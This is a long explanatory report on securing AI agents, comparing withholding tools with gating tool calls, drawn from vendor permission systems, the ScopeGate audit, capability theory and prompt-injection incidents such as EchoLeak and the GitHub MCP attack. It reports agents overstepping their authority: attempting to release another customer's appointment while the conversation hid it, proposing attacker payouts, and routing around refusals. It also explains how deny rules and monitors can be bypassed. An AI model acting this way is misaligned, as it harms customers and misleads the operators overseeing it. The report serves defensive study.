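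In one task that tests compliance more directly, a user asks to move another customer's appointment and claims to be authorized. All sixteen systems had the tool for releasing the appointment's slot. Thirteen tried to use it, ten immediately and three after further requests. The tool refused all 19 calls because it checked who owned the appointment. In 12 of those 13 runs, the agent's messages to the user still passed the benchmark's check on what it said, so a manager who read only the conversation could easily have missed the attempt. Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 never tried. This is only one task, but in thirteen runs the other customer would have lost the appointment if the tool had not checked ownership.

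### Tool names and command patterns

Claude Code and Gemini CLI both use the word "deny" for withholding a tool as well as for refusing a call. In Claude Code, a deny rule for `Bash`, the command-line tool, removes the tool from the model's context. A deny rule for `Bash(rm *)` leaves the tool in place and blocks commands that begin with `rm`, which deletes files. Gemini CLI also hides a tool if a rule denies it regardless of its arguments. Google says hiding the tool is more secure and saves space in the model's context. An administrator who writes only deny rules can therefore end up with a mixture of the two designs.

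Products also resolve conflicts between rules differently. Say a team forbids all `aws` commands, which control Amazon's cloud services, but allows `aws s3 ls`, which lists stored files. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then rules that ask the user, then allow rules, so it blocks the listing command even though a rule allows it. Codex applies the most restrictive matching rule, according to OpenAI, so it blocks the command too. Gemini CLI gives every rule a priority number and applies the matching rule with the highest number, so it allows the listing command if that command's rule has the higher number. In Gemini CLI, an administrator's rules always outrank a user's.

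Command lines are hard to check because a command is a small program in text form. Claude Code splits a compound command into its parts, runs it without asking only if every part is allowed, and applies a deny rule if any part matches. It ignores certain prefixes, such as `timeout`, that only run another command. If it can't fully parse a command, or if the command is longer than 10,000 characters, it asks the user in its standard mode. But deny rules match text, and a differently written command can start the same program. Anthropic warns that a deny pattern covers the form of command Claude usually writes and "isn't a security boundary around the program".

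Some rules fail because of a name or a file location. In Gemini CLI, an underscore in an MCP server's name can make a rule for that server fail without warning. Google also notes that rules in a project's own policy folder currently have no effect. Claude Code catches some mistakes by warning at startup when a deny rule names a tool it doesn't recognize.

### Argument values

A rule on argument values can use business terms. For example, Brooker's sample policy lets one agent call a refund tool when the amount is below 500. The rule applies to each call separately, so it does not enforce the limit of one refund per order that Brooker also wants. To enforce that limit, the gate would need access to a record of earlier refunds. The gate in *Reason Less, Verify More* could do this because it also reads the database.

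Coding agents offer a limited form of argument checking. In Claude Code, a deny rule for `Agent(model:opus)` stops the main agent from starting a helper that runs on the Opus model. Anthropic lets users write this kind of rule to deny a call or to make Claude Code ask the user first, but not to allow a call, because one acceptable value doesn't make the whole call safe. Gemini CLI converts all of a call's arguments to text and compares them with a pattern.

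To block access to the password file, a Claude Code user would add `Read(./.env)` to the deny list. The rule covers the built-in file tools and common shell commands that name a file to read. It does not cover a script that opens the file, because the path never appears in the tool call. Blocking the script too requires a restriction at a level below the tools, such as the operating system.

### Effects

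The operating system can restrict file and network access for every program the agent starts. Codex runs the model's commands in a sandbox that the operating system enforces. By default, these commands have no network access and can write only in the project's folder and temporary directories. OpenAI's *Permissions* shows how to make a project writable but deny access to every file whose name ends in `.env`. The denial applies whether the agent uses a shell command or a script it has just written. If the operating system can't enforce the chosen policy, Codex refuses to run the command.

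Claude Code has a similar sandbox, but according to a University of Vermont guide, it covers only shell commands and whatever they start. Only permission rules restrict the built-in Read tool, so a developer who wants to protect `.env` needs both the sandbox and a permission rule. The guide adds that a user can't override an administrator's deny rule but can loosen the sandbox's limits on reading.

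The Codex sandbox covers only local commands. Connectors to other applications, MCP servers and browser tools have their own controls, so turning off the network for commands does not stop an email connector from sending mail. Rules about web domains limit where traffic goes, but a permitted site may still be untrustworthy. In its own use of Codex, OpenAI allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. An agent may also edit a build script inside the project, which a colleague may later run outside the sandbox.

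When an action would cross one of these limits, Codex can ask for approval, either from the user or from a second model. The second model refuses actions that it rates as critical risks, and allows high-risk actions only if the user has sufficiently authorized them. It can misjudge an action, so it provides less certainty than a fixed rule. OpenAI limits the consequences by sending it only actions that already need approval. Actions that stay inside the sandbox get no review.

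An operating system's rules can refer to files and connections but not to customers or refunds. To get an equally strong rule about payments, a company would have to enforce it in the payment system, which every transfer passes through. Otherwise it has to check the arguments of each tool that can move money.

### Three toolkits without a default check

Mellafe Zuvic's June 2026 audit examined whether toolkits for building agents make that check by default. It covered specific versions of the public source code for LangChain and its companion LangGraph, for LlamaIndex, and for Stripe's Agent Toolkit. Mellafe Zuvic traced what each toolkit does between the model's request and the tool's execution.

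LangChain reads a tool's name and arguments from the model's output, looks up the name in a table and runs the tool. LangGraph works in much the same way. Their shared code usually checks that the arguments have the right form, but it doesn't check their values against a policy. Developers can attach functions that run when a tool is called, but they can't reliably stop the call through a function's return value. They can also add a human approval step, which neither toolkit includes by default. LlamaIndex confirms that the tool exists and then passes it the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit has a fixed action list and a restricted key, but within those limits it forwards whatever amount, customer or payment reference the model supplies.

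Mellafe Zuvic calls this a confused deputy by default. The description applies only when a developer gives an agent tools with real consequences and relies on the standard path to run them. The paper treats the results as design weaknesses and does not allege a specific vulnerability in any product. Stripe also runs a remote server that may make further checks, but its code is not public. A general toolkit can't supply the policy because it has no record of which bank accounts a shop has verified, but it could refuse to move money until the developer supplies one.

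### ScopeGate

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a small program that examines each proposed call in five stages:

1. **Scope.** ScopeGate refuses the call if the policy doesn't list the tool.
2. **Authorization.** Some arguments have a list of permitted values. ScopeGate refuses the call if the model's value is not on the list.
3. **Money ceiling.** For payments and refunds, the amount must be a finite number between zero and a fixed limit.
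4. **Idempotency.** Some tools require an idempotency key, a unique label for one intended operation that lets a payment service recognize a repeat and avoid paying twice. The key must come from the host, and ScopeGate refuses the call if it is missing.
5. **Default deny.** ScopeGate allows the call only if it has passed every earlier stage. Any error in the gate counts as a refusal.

The paper's main example is a merchant's agent with a tool called `update_payout_account`, which changes the account that receives the merchant's money. The policy lists one verified account, `acct_MERCHANT_001`. A manipulated model proposes `acct_ATTACKER_999`, which is equally well-formed. The policy lists the tool, so the call passes the scope stage. The proposed account isn't the verified one, so ScopeGate refuses the call at the authorization stage and the tool never runs. When Mellafe Zuvic sent the same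 call through LangChain's standard path, the simulated payment system changed the account.

ScopeGate refuses unlisted tools, so a newly installed tool that could also redirect payments stays blocked until someone writes a rule for it. A list of forbidden commands wouldn't block the new tool by default. But ScopeGate's rules check argument values, so a refund below the ceiling to a real customer who isn't owed one would pass every stage.

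### Keeping the policy away from the model

The verified set protects the merchant only if the model can't add to it. A prompt injection can change the account the model proposes, but not a list that the merchant's staff wrote and the host loaded from elsewhere. If the model chose its own limits, the text that corrupted the call could corrupt the limits too. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from model output, directly or indirectly, even when someone drafts the policy in advance. The policy must also stay unchanged throughout the conversation.

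Coding agents take some of these precautions. Codex makes its own configuration folder read-only, even inside a project the agent can otherwise edit. On Linux and macOS, Gemini CLI accepts policies from the administrator's standard directory only if the root account owns that directory. Claude Code lets administrators set rules that users and projects can't override. It also applies a downloaded project's deny rules immediately, because they only restrict the agent, but doesn't apply the project's allow rules until the user agrees to trust the folder.

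Few products fully meet Mellafe Zuvic's standard. When a Claude Code user approves a command and chooses not to be asked again, the program can save an allow rule based on the command the model proposed. That rule comes from model output, although a person has approved it and Anthropic offers the option only when the prompt can show everything the rule would allow. Users can also change the rules during a task. On a machine without an administrator's settings or a company login, some add-ons can approve calls that a deny rule refuses. Amazon's gateway translates plain-language policies into formal rules, which would also fail the standard if a language model does the translation. Rules that a model drafts and a person reviews are still much safer than limits the model can change while it works, but their safety depends on how carefully the person reads them.

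### The ScopeGate tests

Mellafe Zuvic first tried 48 prepared calls that ScopeGate should refuse. Some had altered spellings, wrong data types, strange amounts or missing idempotency keys. The final version allowed none of them.

The tests had exposed a real bug in an earlier version, which allowed an amount of NaN, or "not a number". Programs use this value for undefined results such as zero divided by zero, and any test of whether NaN is larger or smaller than another number comes out false. Write $a$ for the amount and $L$ for the limit. The earlier version refused a payment if

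$$a > L,$$

which is false for NaN, so the payment went through. The repaired version allows a payment only if

$$a \text{ is finite and } 0 \le a \le L,$$

and NaN fails that test. A check that states what is acceptable rejects odd values that its programmer never thought of.

In a second test, the model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds. It received the reason for each refusal and could use it to adjust its next attempt. An agent that lacked the tool would not get this feedback. GLM-5.2 made 29 unauthorized calls, and ScopeGate refused them all. Nine other attempts were malformed, and the remaining two were legitimate calls that ScopeGate allowed.

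ScopeGate also has to allow legitimate calls. It refused none of ten such calls by two models, but the sample is very small. A gate that wrongly refused one legitimate call in five would still allow all ten about 11% of the time.

Mellafe Zuvic also ran a simulated payment agent on Latam-GPT, glm-4.5-air and gpt-4o-mini. Each model proposed the unauthorized payout in all ten of its trials, and ScopeGate refused every one. A single author designed the gate and ran the tests, and all the payments were simulated. Persuasive text can't change the result of a lookup in a fixed list, so these results mainly show that the code does what its author intended. They don't show how well a real business could keep its lists of accounts, customers and limits correct as they change.

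### How often models attempt forbidden calls

To estimate how often such a gate would have to refuse a call, Mellafe Zuvic used a companion benchmark in which 27 models read material containing prompt injections. The 12 cheaper models, of the kind a company might use for large volumes of routine work, attempted the unauthorized action at an average rate of 0.603, compared with 0.189 for the 15 flagship models. The test environment blocked any real effect, so these rates measure attempts, not breaches. The paper gives no confidence interval for the comparison, and both groups include models with high rates. Individual rates ranged from 0 for gemini-3.1-pro-preview to 1 for gpt-4o-mini.

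The rates depend heavily on how the injection presents its request. In a separate comparison, glm-4.7 attempted the action at a rate of 0.283 when the injection was crude and 1.000 when it made the action seem necessary for the user's task. For mistral-large, the rate rose from 0.027 to 0.459. All the scenarios in that comparison came from one author's collection, delivered the injection the same way and lasted a single turn.

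Latam-GPT's results show especially clearly the risk of relying on a low score. When the benchmark's injections were in Spanish and tied to the user's task, the model attempted the forbidden action at a rate of only 0.040. In the payment trials, also in Spanish, it attempted the payout ten times out of ten. A company that saw only the benchmark result might have decided it didn't need a gate.

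## Whether the two designs are equivalent

Withholding tools and refusing calls can be equivalent, but only in which calls run. A gate that refuses every tool outside a short list allows exactly the same calls as a host that offers only that list. Security researchers noticed a similar match between access lists and handles in the 1970s, and many came to treat the two as interchangeable.

### One table read two ways

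In 1971 Butler Lampson described permissions as a table, which researchers now call the access matrix. It has a row for each subject (a person or a program) and a column for each resource. A shop whose support agent answers customers might have this one:

| | Order notes | Price list | Refund ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | read, write | read | none |
| Support agent | read, write | read | write |
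| Accountant | read | read, write | read, write |

The host can record the same nine cells in two ways. If it stores each column with its resource, it has access lists. The ledger's list names the support agent and the accountant, and the host checks it whenever someone asks for the ledger by name. If the host stores each row with its subject, it has lists of handles, and the support agent holds a handle for each of the three resources.

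The same reasoning applies to tool calls. Let $Q$ be the finite set of calls an agent could propose and $T$ the tools on its list. Under omission, the host runs

$$Q_T = \{q \in Q : \mathrm{tool}(q) \in T\}.$$

Under denial with a gate $g$, it runs

$$Q_g = \{q \in Q : g(q) = \text{allow}\}.$$

If the gate allows a call exactly when its tool is in $T$, the two sets are identical. In principle, the conversion also works in the other direction. A gate that checks arguments permits some finite set of calls, and a programmer could write a separate tool with no arguments for each call. A shop with 12 approved recipients and five standard letters would need 60 tools. If a rule depends on changing facts, such as whether an order already has a refund, the host could rebuild the tool list before every step.

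*Reconfigurable Action Theories* (Ji, 2026) proves a more general result of this kind. Its theory describes hosts that add and remove tools while they run. If the catalogue of components is fixed and the number of steps is limited, an ordinary theory with an unchanging list of actions can represent the same executions by using flags to mark which actions are available.

These results compare what two hosts do with the same sequence of proposed calls. But the calls a model proposes depend on its context, including the tool list and any refusals, so two hosts that filter calls identically can still receive different calls.

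### What the matrix leaves out

In *Capability Myths Demolished*, Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003) use the name "Equivalence Myth" for the belief that access lists and handles are the same thing. They object that the matrix records only who may do what at one moment, not how a subject indicates which resource it means or how the cells change. Lampson had proposed rules for changing the cells, but most people who later learned about the matrix remembered only the table.

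An access list is kept with the resource and lists the subjects allowed to use it, so the subjects need a separate way to refer to the resource, usually a shared set of names. A handle is held by the subject, and it both identifies the resource and grants access to it. Suppose a customer asks the support agent to save a summary of their conversation and gives the refund ledger as the destination. A host that uses names checks whether the agent may write to the ledger, finds that it may, and overwrites the refunds. A host that uses handles requires the customer to supply one for the destination. The customer has no handle for the ledger, so they can't direct the summary there. Both hosts enforce the same matrix, including the agent's right to write to the ledger. Like Hardy's compiler example, this case shows that the matrix alone doesn't determine what happens.

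A program can still confuse its handles. Miller and colleagues compare a careless program to someone who tries every key on the ring until one opens the door. To stay safe, a program has to remember what each handle is for. A language model may struggle to do this reliably, because planted text might persuade it to save the summary through its own ledger handle. The host can prevent this by providing a saving tool whose code writes only to the customer's destination.

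Handles also need to be as specific as the resources. POSIX capabilities, a Unix feature, give each program permission flags, but the flags are fixed, and one lets a program change the owner of any file on the machine. A short tool list that includes a general `send_email` has the same weakness.

### Who can pass authority on

In 1984 W. E. Boebert argued that a pure capability system could not stop secrets from flowing to people without clearance. In his example, a program with low clearance has a handle that lets it write to a low-level memory segment, and it stores a copy of the handle in that segment. A program with high clearance is allowed to read the segment, so it can take the handle and use it to write secrets there, where the first program can read them. Later researchers cited this as proof that capability systems cannot confine information.

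Miller and colleagues reply that the argument works only if a program can send a handle anywhere it can send data. Most capability systems store the two separately, so a program with permission to read data from a segment can't extract a handle from it. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro trace several such mistaken proofs to analyses that looked only at the arrangement of access rights. Boebert's argument does apply to agents whose credentials are strings of text.

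Access lists and handles also differ in who can change them. Anyone who can edit a resource's access list can usually edit all of it, whereas in a capability system each subject manages its own handles. Access lists also need names for subjects, so administrators prefer stable subjects such as user accounts. Suppose the support agent starts a helper to look up one price. With handles, the agent passes the helper only the handle for the price list, whereas access lists require someone to register the helper and add it to the price list's column. In practice, the helper often runs under the agent's account instead, so it can also write to the refund ledger.

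Some of these differences come from how access lists were built in the past. Miller and colleagues say that an access list can never combine naming with permission, but they describe its other limits as true "in practice". Lampson had already suggested treating each running program as a separate subject. A modern host could give every helper its own identity and its own entries in the gate's policy, which would remove much of the difference in the price-list example.

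In *Capability Myths Demolished*, a mailing-list post named after the paper, Frantz (2015) quotes Jerry Leichter's complaint that the paper "cheats a bit" by answering each supposed limit of capabilities with an extension to the model. In the same thread, Gutmann (2015) objected that a writer can demolish all sorts of "myths" with carefully chosen examples and theoretical solutions that needn't work in practice. Leichter's complaint is weak on revocation, because Redell described the forwarding method in 1974 and later systems implemented it. Gutmann's objection is stronger, since mainstream operating systems still protect files mainly with access lists. Neither criticism affects the ledger example, which depends only on the separation of names from permissions.

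### Blocked actions and absent actions

Ji's theory gives the difference between a disabled tool and a missing one a precise form. It groups a tool's actions, rules and stored state into a module. If $K$ is the set of modules the host has loaded, $\mathcal{A}[K]$ is the set of actions that currently exist. An action $a$ is absent if

$$a \notin \mathcal{A}[K].$$

It is blocked if $a \in \mathcal{A}[K]$ but a rule forbids it in the current state.

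Blocking a tool preserves its state, but removing the tool discards it. In Ji's example, an agent needs to multiply 23 by 17. Before the host loads a calculator, the theory contains no multiplication action. After loading, the action exists, but a rule blocks it until the host registers the calculator. The agent can then multiply and store the answer, 391. Once the task is marked as finished, the rule blocks multiplication again, but the answer stays in the calculator. If the host unloads the calculator and loads it again, the answer is gone and the host has to register the calculator again.

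Ji compared such models with local runs of three real agent hosts. The runs covered 76 attempts to call a tool, change a component or edit a file. The hosts carried out 61 and refused 15, and the models predicted every outcome. This is evidence that the models are accurate in a few short workflows, but it doesn't measure how secure the hosts are.

The runs include examples of both kinds of restriction. In Pi, a coding agent, Ji disabled a tool that repeats text back. Pi kept the tool's definition but rejected calls to it, so the action was blocked. In OpenHands, another coding agent, a server removed an arithmetic tool entirely, and a later call failed. The agent could still read a report it had written with the tool's result, because removing a tool doesn't undo its earlier effects.

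Another Pi workflow shows that an operator can't tell the two designs apart from the model's tool list, because an agent may still get a hidden tool's effects through another tool. Pi did not list a search tool for the model and rejected direct calls to it, but a second tool that the model could call could still run searches internally. In Ji's terms, the search actions were present and only the direct one was blocked. The internal searches failed only after the server withdrew the search tool.

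The two designs also fail in opposite ways when a component is removed, because the agent loses power if the component is a tool but regains it if the component is a check. DeepSeek Harness, the third host, has an optional plugin that blocks the agent from overwriting a file unless the agent has seen its current version. With the plugin loaded, the host rejected a write after another program had changed the file. Ji then unloaded the plugin and changed the file again, and the agent's write went through without another read.

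Adding a tool also differs from adding a policy plugin. Ji proves that, under certain conditions, a new module that shares no actions or state with the existing ones leaves their behaviour unchanged. A designer can therefore add an independent tool without re-examining every earlier workflow. The proof doesn't cover a new policy plugin, because the plugin is meant to restrict existing actions.

### What a refusal reveals

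Some developers prefer omission because a refusal gives the agent something to react to. CLI Agent Harness' *Why "Deny" is Dangerous*, a blog post from a project that builds hosts of this kind, describes a hypothetical agent that follows a planted instruction to delete a database table. When the gate refuses the deletion, the agent looks for another command that would destroy the data. The project's host shows the model only the tools declared for its session. If the model calls an undeclared tool anyway, the host rejects the call as unknown before checking any policy.

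The post contains no measurements, and its example doesn't isolate the effect of the refusal. In the example, an agent has a general database tool, and a gate blocks one kind of command. If a different destructive command gets through, that is because no rule covers it, and it would have got through on the first attempt too. The proposed remedy removes the whole tool, which also prevents every legitimate query. A fairer comparison would be between a missing tool and a gate that refuses every call to that tool, since rewording the command wouldn't help the agent get past such a gate.

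The argument would still have force if agents tried harder to reach the same effect after a refusal than after finding no tool. That depends on how agents behave, and *From Denial to Detour* (Lian, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) measures how they react to refusals. Withholding a tool also doesn't always keep the model from knowing about it. A Claude Code user can withdraw a tool mid-session. Anthropic states that Claude can't call the tool from its next tool call on, but Claude may already have seen its definition.

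Refusals can also disclose facts about what they protect. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, considers an agent that asks for a protected file. If the reply is "permission denied" rather than "file not found", the agent learns that the file exists without reading any of it. The agent could pass that fact to an outsider in a later message. A monitor that only tracks where data came from would not flag the message, because it contains no data from the file. Repeated requests can reveal more, since $n$ yes-or-no answers can distinguish up to $2^n$ possibilities.

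Chinaei's monitor, ARM, records refusals in a graph of the session, alongside successful calls and the data they returned. It links each refusal to the agent's next call and blocks that call in case the refusal influenced it. Chinaei tested ARM on three hand-built scenarios, without a frontier model choosing the calls. Only one scenario involved a refusal. ARM blocked the harmful final call in all three, while a simpler monitor that checked whether a value had appeared earlier in the session allowed it in all three. Chinaei acknowledges that the rule will miss leaks that happen several steps later and will stop some innocent calls. For example, it could stop an agent that asks for the wrong file and then tries to open one it is allowed to read.

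The refusal in that test also reveals less than Chinaei suggests. ARM refuses the file because its path matches a list of protected patterns, and it would give the same answer if the file didn't exist. The agent learns something about the policy but nothing about the disk. More generally, write $r(x, w)$ for the reply to a request $x$ when the hidden facts are $w$. The reply discloses nothing about those facts if

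$$r(x, w) = r(x, w') \quad \text{for all } w \text{ and } w'.$$

A gate satisfies this condition for the calls it refuses if its decisions depend only on the request and fixed rules. A gate that also looks up records may not satisfy it. For example, if it refuses a refund because the order was already refunded, the refusal reveals the earlier refund, whereas withholding the refund tool would reveal nothing about any order.

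Knowing the rules doesn't necessarily help an attacker get past them. When Mellafe Zuvic fed ScopeGate's reasons for refusal back to an attacking model, none of the model's 29 unauthorized calls got through. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into gates that software can verify in advance, reports a similar result for banking tasks. None of its 572 attack trials, some of which used an adaptive attack, led to a completed call that used the attacker's account or credential. The agent issued such a call in 240 of the trials, and the gate refused every one that reached it.

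A fixed list like ScopeGate's gives the same answer however well an attacker understands it, but when a gate matches patterns in a command, each refusal helps the attacker learn which wordings the pattern covers. The danger of explaining a refusal therefore depends on how complete the rule is. If the rule misses a route to the effect, keeping the rule secret may delay the discovery of that route but won't close it.

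### What the operator and the user learn

Withholding a tool can hide an attack from the people who run the agent. According to Mellafe Zuvic, a call to a missing tool in LlamaIndex gives the model a tool-not-found result "rather than a security event". An operator who searches the logs for refusals would miss that call. If the model never tries to call the missing tool, there is no call to log, even when planted text has changed what the agent is trying to do.

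A call to an unknown tool is also hard to interpret, because the model may have got a name slightly wrong or the host may have withdrawn the tool since the model last received the list. In Ji's OpenHands test, the failed call came from a saved definition of a tool that had worked earlier in the same session. An attempt to redirect a merchant's payments to an unlisted account has fewer innocent explanations, and a gate that refuses it can record the account number.

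Chinaei's monitor keeps such a record for both allowed and refused calls. Each entry contains the tool's name, the arguments, the decision, the reason for it, and the result of each layer of checks. It also contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous entry, so altering an old entry breaks the chain from that point on. Refusals can be the only visible sign of trouble, as they were for most of the Salesforce agents that tried to release another customer's appointment slot.

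A log of refusals can also be misleading. Lian and colleagues point out that when an agent is refused one call and then uses another tool to get the same effect, the log shows a refusal followed by an ordinary permitted call. An operator who counts only refusals would conclude that the control had worked.

Hosts that omit tools could narrow the gap by treating calls to unknown tools as security events. CLI Agent Harness already gives such calls their own decision code, which an operator could search for. But no host can log the calls an agent would have made if it had been offered the tool, so an operator who omits tools gives up that evidence in exchange for the lower risk.

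An honest user also benefits from a refusal that gives a reason. Suppose an employee asks an agent to send a report to a client, and the gate refuses the call, citing a company policy against sending customer data outside the firm. The agent can pass this on, and the employee can remove the data or ask for an exception. If the agent has no tool for sending mail, it can say that it can't send the report, but it may not be able to explain whether the cause is a rule, a fault or a feature that nobody installed. The operator can explain the restriction in the agent's instructions, but this also reveals the withheld action to the model.

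## Evidence from prompt injection and confused-deputy failures

A prompt-injected agent rarely has to break into anything, because it already has permissions that its user gave it for other work. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) calls such an agent a confused deputy because it works against its task using only the authority it was granted. If the agent has ambient authority through the host's credentials, the attacker can use everything those credentials give access to.

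### When the agent has access and the user does not

Siu and colleagues give a formal condition for a confused deputy. Let $R$ be the set of permissions, where $(x, y) \in R$ means that $x$ may access $y$. An agent that accesses a target for a logged-in user is a confused deputy if

$$(s_{\text{user}}, s_{\text{target}}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (s_{\text{agent}}, s_{\text{target}}) \in R.$$

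In one example, an employee asks an agent to show everyone's salaries. The employee doesn't have permission to read the HR database, but the agent does, because it also performs administrative tasks. Since the request comes from the agent, the database checks the agent's permissions and returns the salaries.

Either design can prevent this. Under omission, the host connects to the database with the employee's own login, so the agent can't reach anyone else's salary. Under denial, the agent keeps its broad login, and before each query a gate checks whether the pair (employee, HR database) is in $R$. Both depend on the host being able to identify who is asking, which may not be possible if a whole company shares one agent account.

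Prompt injection usually doesn't meet this condition, and Siu and colleagues define it separately. Suppose an HR manager, who may see every salary, asks the agent to summarize job applications, and one application contains a planted instruction to disclose salaries. The manager has permission, so the condition is false. It becomes true if the applicant, who wrote the instruction, takes the manager's place:

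$$(s_{\text{applicant}}, s_{\text{target}}) \notin R \quad \text{and} \quad (s_{\text{agent}}, s_{\text{target}}) \in R.$$

Limiting the agent to its user's permissions would stop the employee but not the applicant, who is borrowing the manager's permissions. To check the applicant's permissions instead, a gate would have to trace the query back to the application. Siu and colleagues include in their framework a function that traces each action to the inputs that served as instructions, but they present it as an ideal that real systems only approximate.

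### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions using a company's own data. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* lists email, OneDrive files, Teams chats and internal SharePoint documents among the material Copilot could reach. In June 2025, Aim Security reported that an outsider could extract such data by sending an email, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, called EchoLeak, on its own servers, and SecurityWeek reported that customers did not need to do anything.

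*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) identifies four ingredients of the Copilot flaw: an outsider's email, Copilot's access to company content, a model that followed instructions in retrieved text, and a route for outgoing requests. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Microsoft knew of no attacks on customers.

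Copilot needs to read some of the company's mail and documents to answer questions about work, but it doesn't need to contact a server that an outsider chose. Leaving out the route for outgoing requests would therefore have kept the data inside the company with little effect on Copilot's answers. Leaving outsiders' mail out of its searches would also have worked, but then Copilot couldn't have answered questions about a customer's message.

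A value check could have stopped the Copilot leak if it had examined the destination of each outgoing request, provided that no approved destination would pass the data on. Checking whether the user could read a document would not have helped, because Copilot, according to TechRepublic, already followed a strict permission model.

The check also has to run where the outgoing request is sent. Researchers demonstrated a related flaw, ShadowLeak, in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when it was connected to Gmail. The request came from the service's own servers, so monitoring on the user's computer or company network could miss it. The flaw was reported in June 2025 and fixed in early August.

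### The GitHub MCP server

GitHub's MCP server lets an agent work with code repositories, which can be public or private. In 2025 the security company Invariant Labs demonstrated an attack on a user who had one of each. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, on a public repository. When the user asked an agent to look at the public repository's issues, one planted by the attacker led the agent to copy private data into a public pull request, which is a proposed change to the code.

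heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the server worked through the user's account, so the agent could also reach the private repository. The task only required it to read issues in one public repository and perhaps propose changes there. A credential limited to that repository would have stopped the attack, because the agent would have had no private data to copy. Removing the pull request tool would have closed this route, but an agent that fixes reported bugs needs it.

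A gate that checked argument values could also have worked. The server's tools take a repository name as an argument, and the gate could have refused any name other than the one in the user's request. A person could have made the same check. DevClass's *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that carefully approving each action would prevent the attack, but that the researchers suspected many users choose "always allow".

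The researchers considered this an architectural problem rather than a bug in the server's code, and GitHub responded with several new controls. In August 2025, GitHub began scanning the inputs of tool calls on public repositories for secrets such as passwords and blocking calls that contained them. The scan would not catch other private information, such as a business plan. In December, GitHub let users choose which tools the server offers. This is a form of omission, but a file-reading tool that users keep can still reach every repository the credential covers.

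GitHub also added Lockdown mode, which restricts what the agent reads. According to GitHub, in public repositories the mode shows the agent only content from people with permission to change the code. This keeps out instructions planted by outsiders, but it also keeps out their genuine bug reports.

Lockdown mode later had its own confused-deputy problem. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026), a server shared by several users ran everyone's Lockdown checks with the credentials of whoever had connected first. The result for one user's repository could therefore depend on what another user was allowed to see. GitHub's advisory, reproduced by Docker, warns that a wrong result could let untrusted content reach the model. If the first user's credential expired, the checks failed for everyone until someone restarted the server.

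### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Both attacks required the three things that Willison (2025) describes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find valuable data and send it out. Willison lists more than a dozen earlier cases in other products and notes that vendors usually fixed them by blocking the route through which data could leave.

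That option is less available to people who assemble their own set of tools. Each vendor can secure its own product but can't control what happens when a user combines one company's mail reader with another's web browser. It is also easy to overlook some of the ways data can leak, since loading an image or offering the user a link can send data to an outside server.

*Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes a filter that automatically removes any combination of permissions that would complete the trifecta, after other parts of the system have proposed what an agent should have. The paper calls an agent with all three "unconditionally exploitable", which is too strong, because models sometimes ignore planted instructions. Willison's argument needs only the weaker claim that catching 95% of attacks is inadequate because an attacker can keep trying.

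The trifecta covers only theft. An injected agent that deletes a database has stolen nothing. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) addresses this by widening the list. Within one session, an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- **A:** it processes untrusted input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

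If a task needs all three, Meta recommends human approval or some other reliable check. In its example, an agent that manages a mailbox could read only mail from trusted senders, which removes A. It could run in a test environment without private data, which removes B. Or it could send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, which restricts C. In the last case the agent still has a tool for sending mail, so Meta's rule allows refusing calls as well as withholding tools.

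Willison welcomed the wider rule in *New prompt injection papers* (2025), but urged great caution about any agent that can change state in response to untrusted input. The rule allows such an agent, which has properties A and C, if it lacks B. Under Meta's wording, an agent without B has no access to sensitive systems, which limits the danger, but someone has to decide which systems are sensitive. Meta also warns that people may approve requests without reading them, and that some desirable uses, such as agents that work unattended in the background, fit the rule poorly.

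Another weakness appears when agents work together. Alhindi (2026), in *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, built a team of five agents that pays a firm's suppliers. One agent reads email but can't see the firm's records or make payments. The other four can see private data and change something, but can't read email. Every agent satisfies the Rule of Two, but they pass text to each other, so an instruction in an email can travel to an agent that can act on it. In Meta's letters, a team breaks the rule if

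$$\exists x \in \mathrm{Reach}(A) \cap \mathrm{Reach}(B) \text{ such that } x \text{ has } C,$$

where $\mathrm{Reach}(A)$ is the set of agents that untrusted text can reach, directly or through other agents, and $\mathrm{Reach}(B)$ is the same for private data. Four of the five agents fail this test.

Alhindi then ran the team 40 times with a malicious email asking to change a supplier's bank details. The request reached the coordinating agent in 23 runs, and that agent changed the supplier's account in 7 of them. No money reached the attacker in these runs because the invoices had already been approved for payment to the old account, but the next payment would have gone to the new one.

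Alhindi fixed this by replacing the email agent with a small parser, containing no language model, that passes on only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, withholding the rest of the text. In another 40 runs, no part of the malicious request reached any agent, and no account changed. A team that has to summarize customers' letters couldn't use this fix, because it needs the letters themselves.

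### Withholding functions on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the standard benchmark for prompt injection, lets researchers compare such defenses on the same tasks. It simulates banking, Slack messaging, travel booking and office work. Its full set has 97 user tasks and 629 attack cases, in which an attacker has planted an instruction in something the agent reads. The benchmark measures how often the attacker achieves their goal and how often the agent finishes the user's task.

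Alhindi used the banking and Slack cases to measure the effect of omission. The agent ran on seL4, a small operating-system kernel that lets a program act only through handles it holds. In one condition the agent had a handle for every function, and in the other it had handles only for the functions its current task needed. The model, gpt-4o-mini, saw the full list of functions in both conditions, so any difference in results came from the missing handles.

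Attacks succeeded 48% of the time when the model had every handle and 7% when it had only the necessary ones. The fooled model made 2,095 calls to functions it had no handle for, and the kernel refused them all. From the model's side, withholding handles resembled refusing calls, because the functions it couldn't use were still visible.

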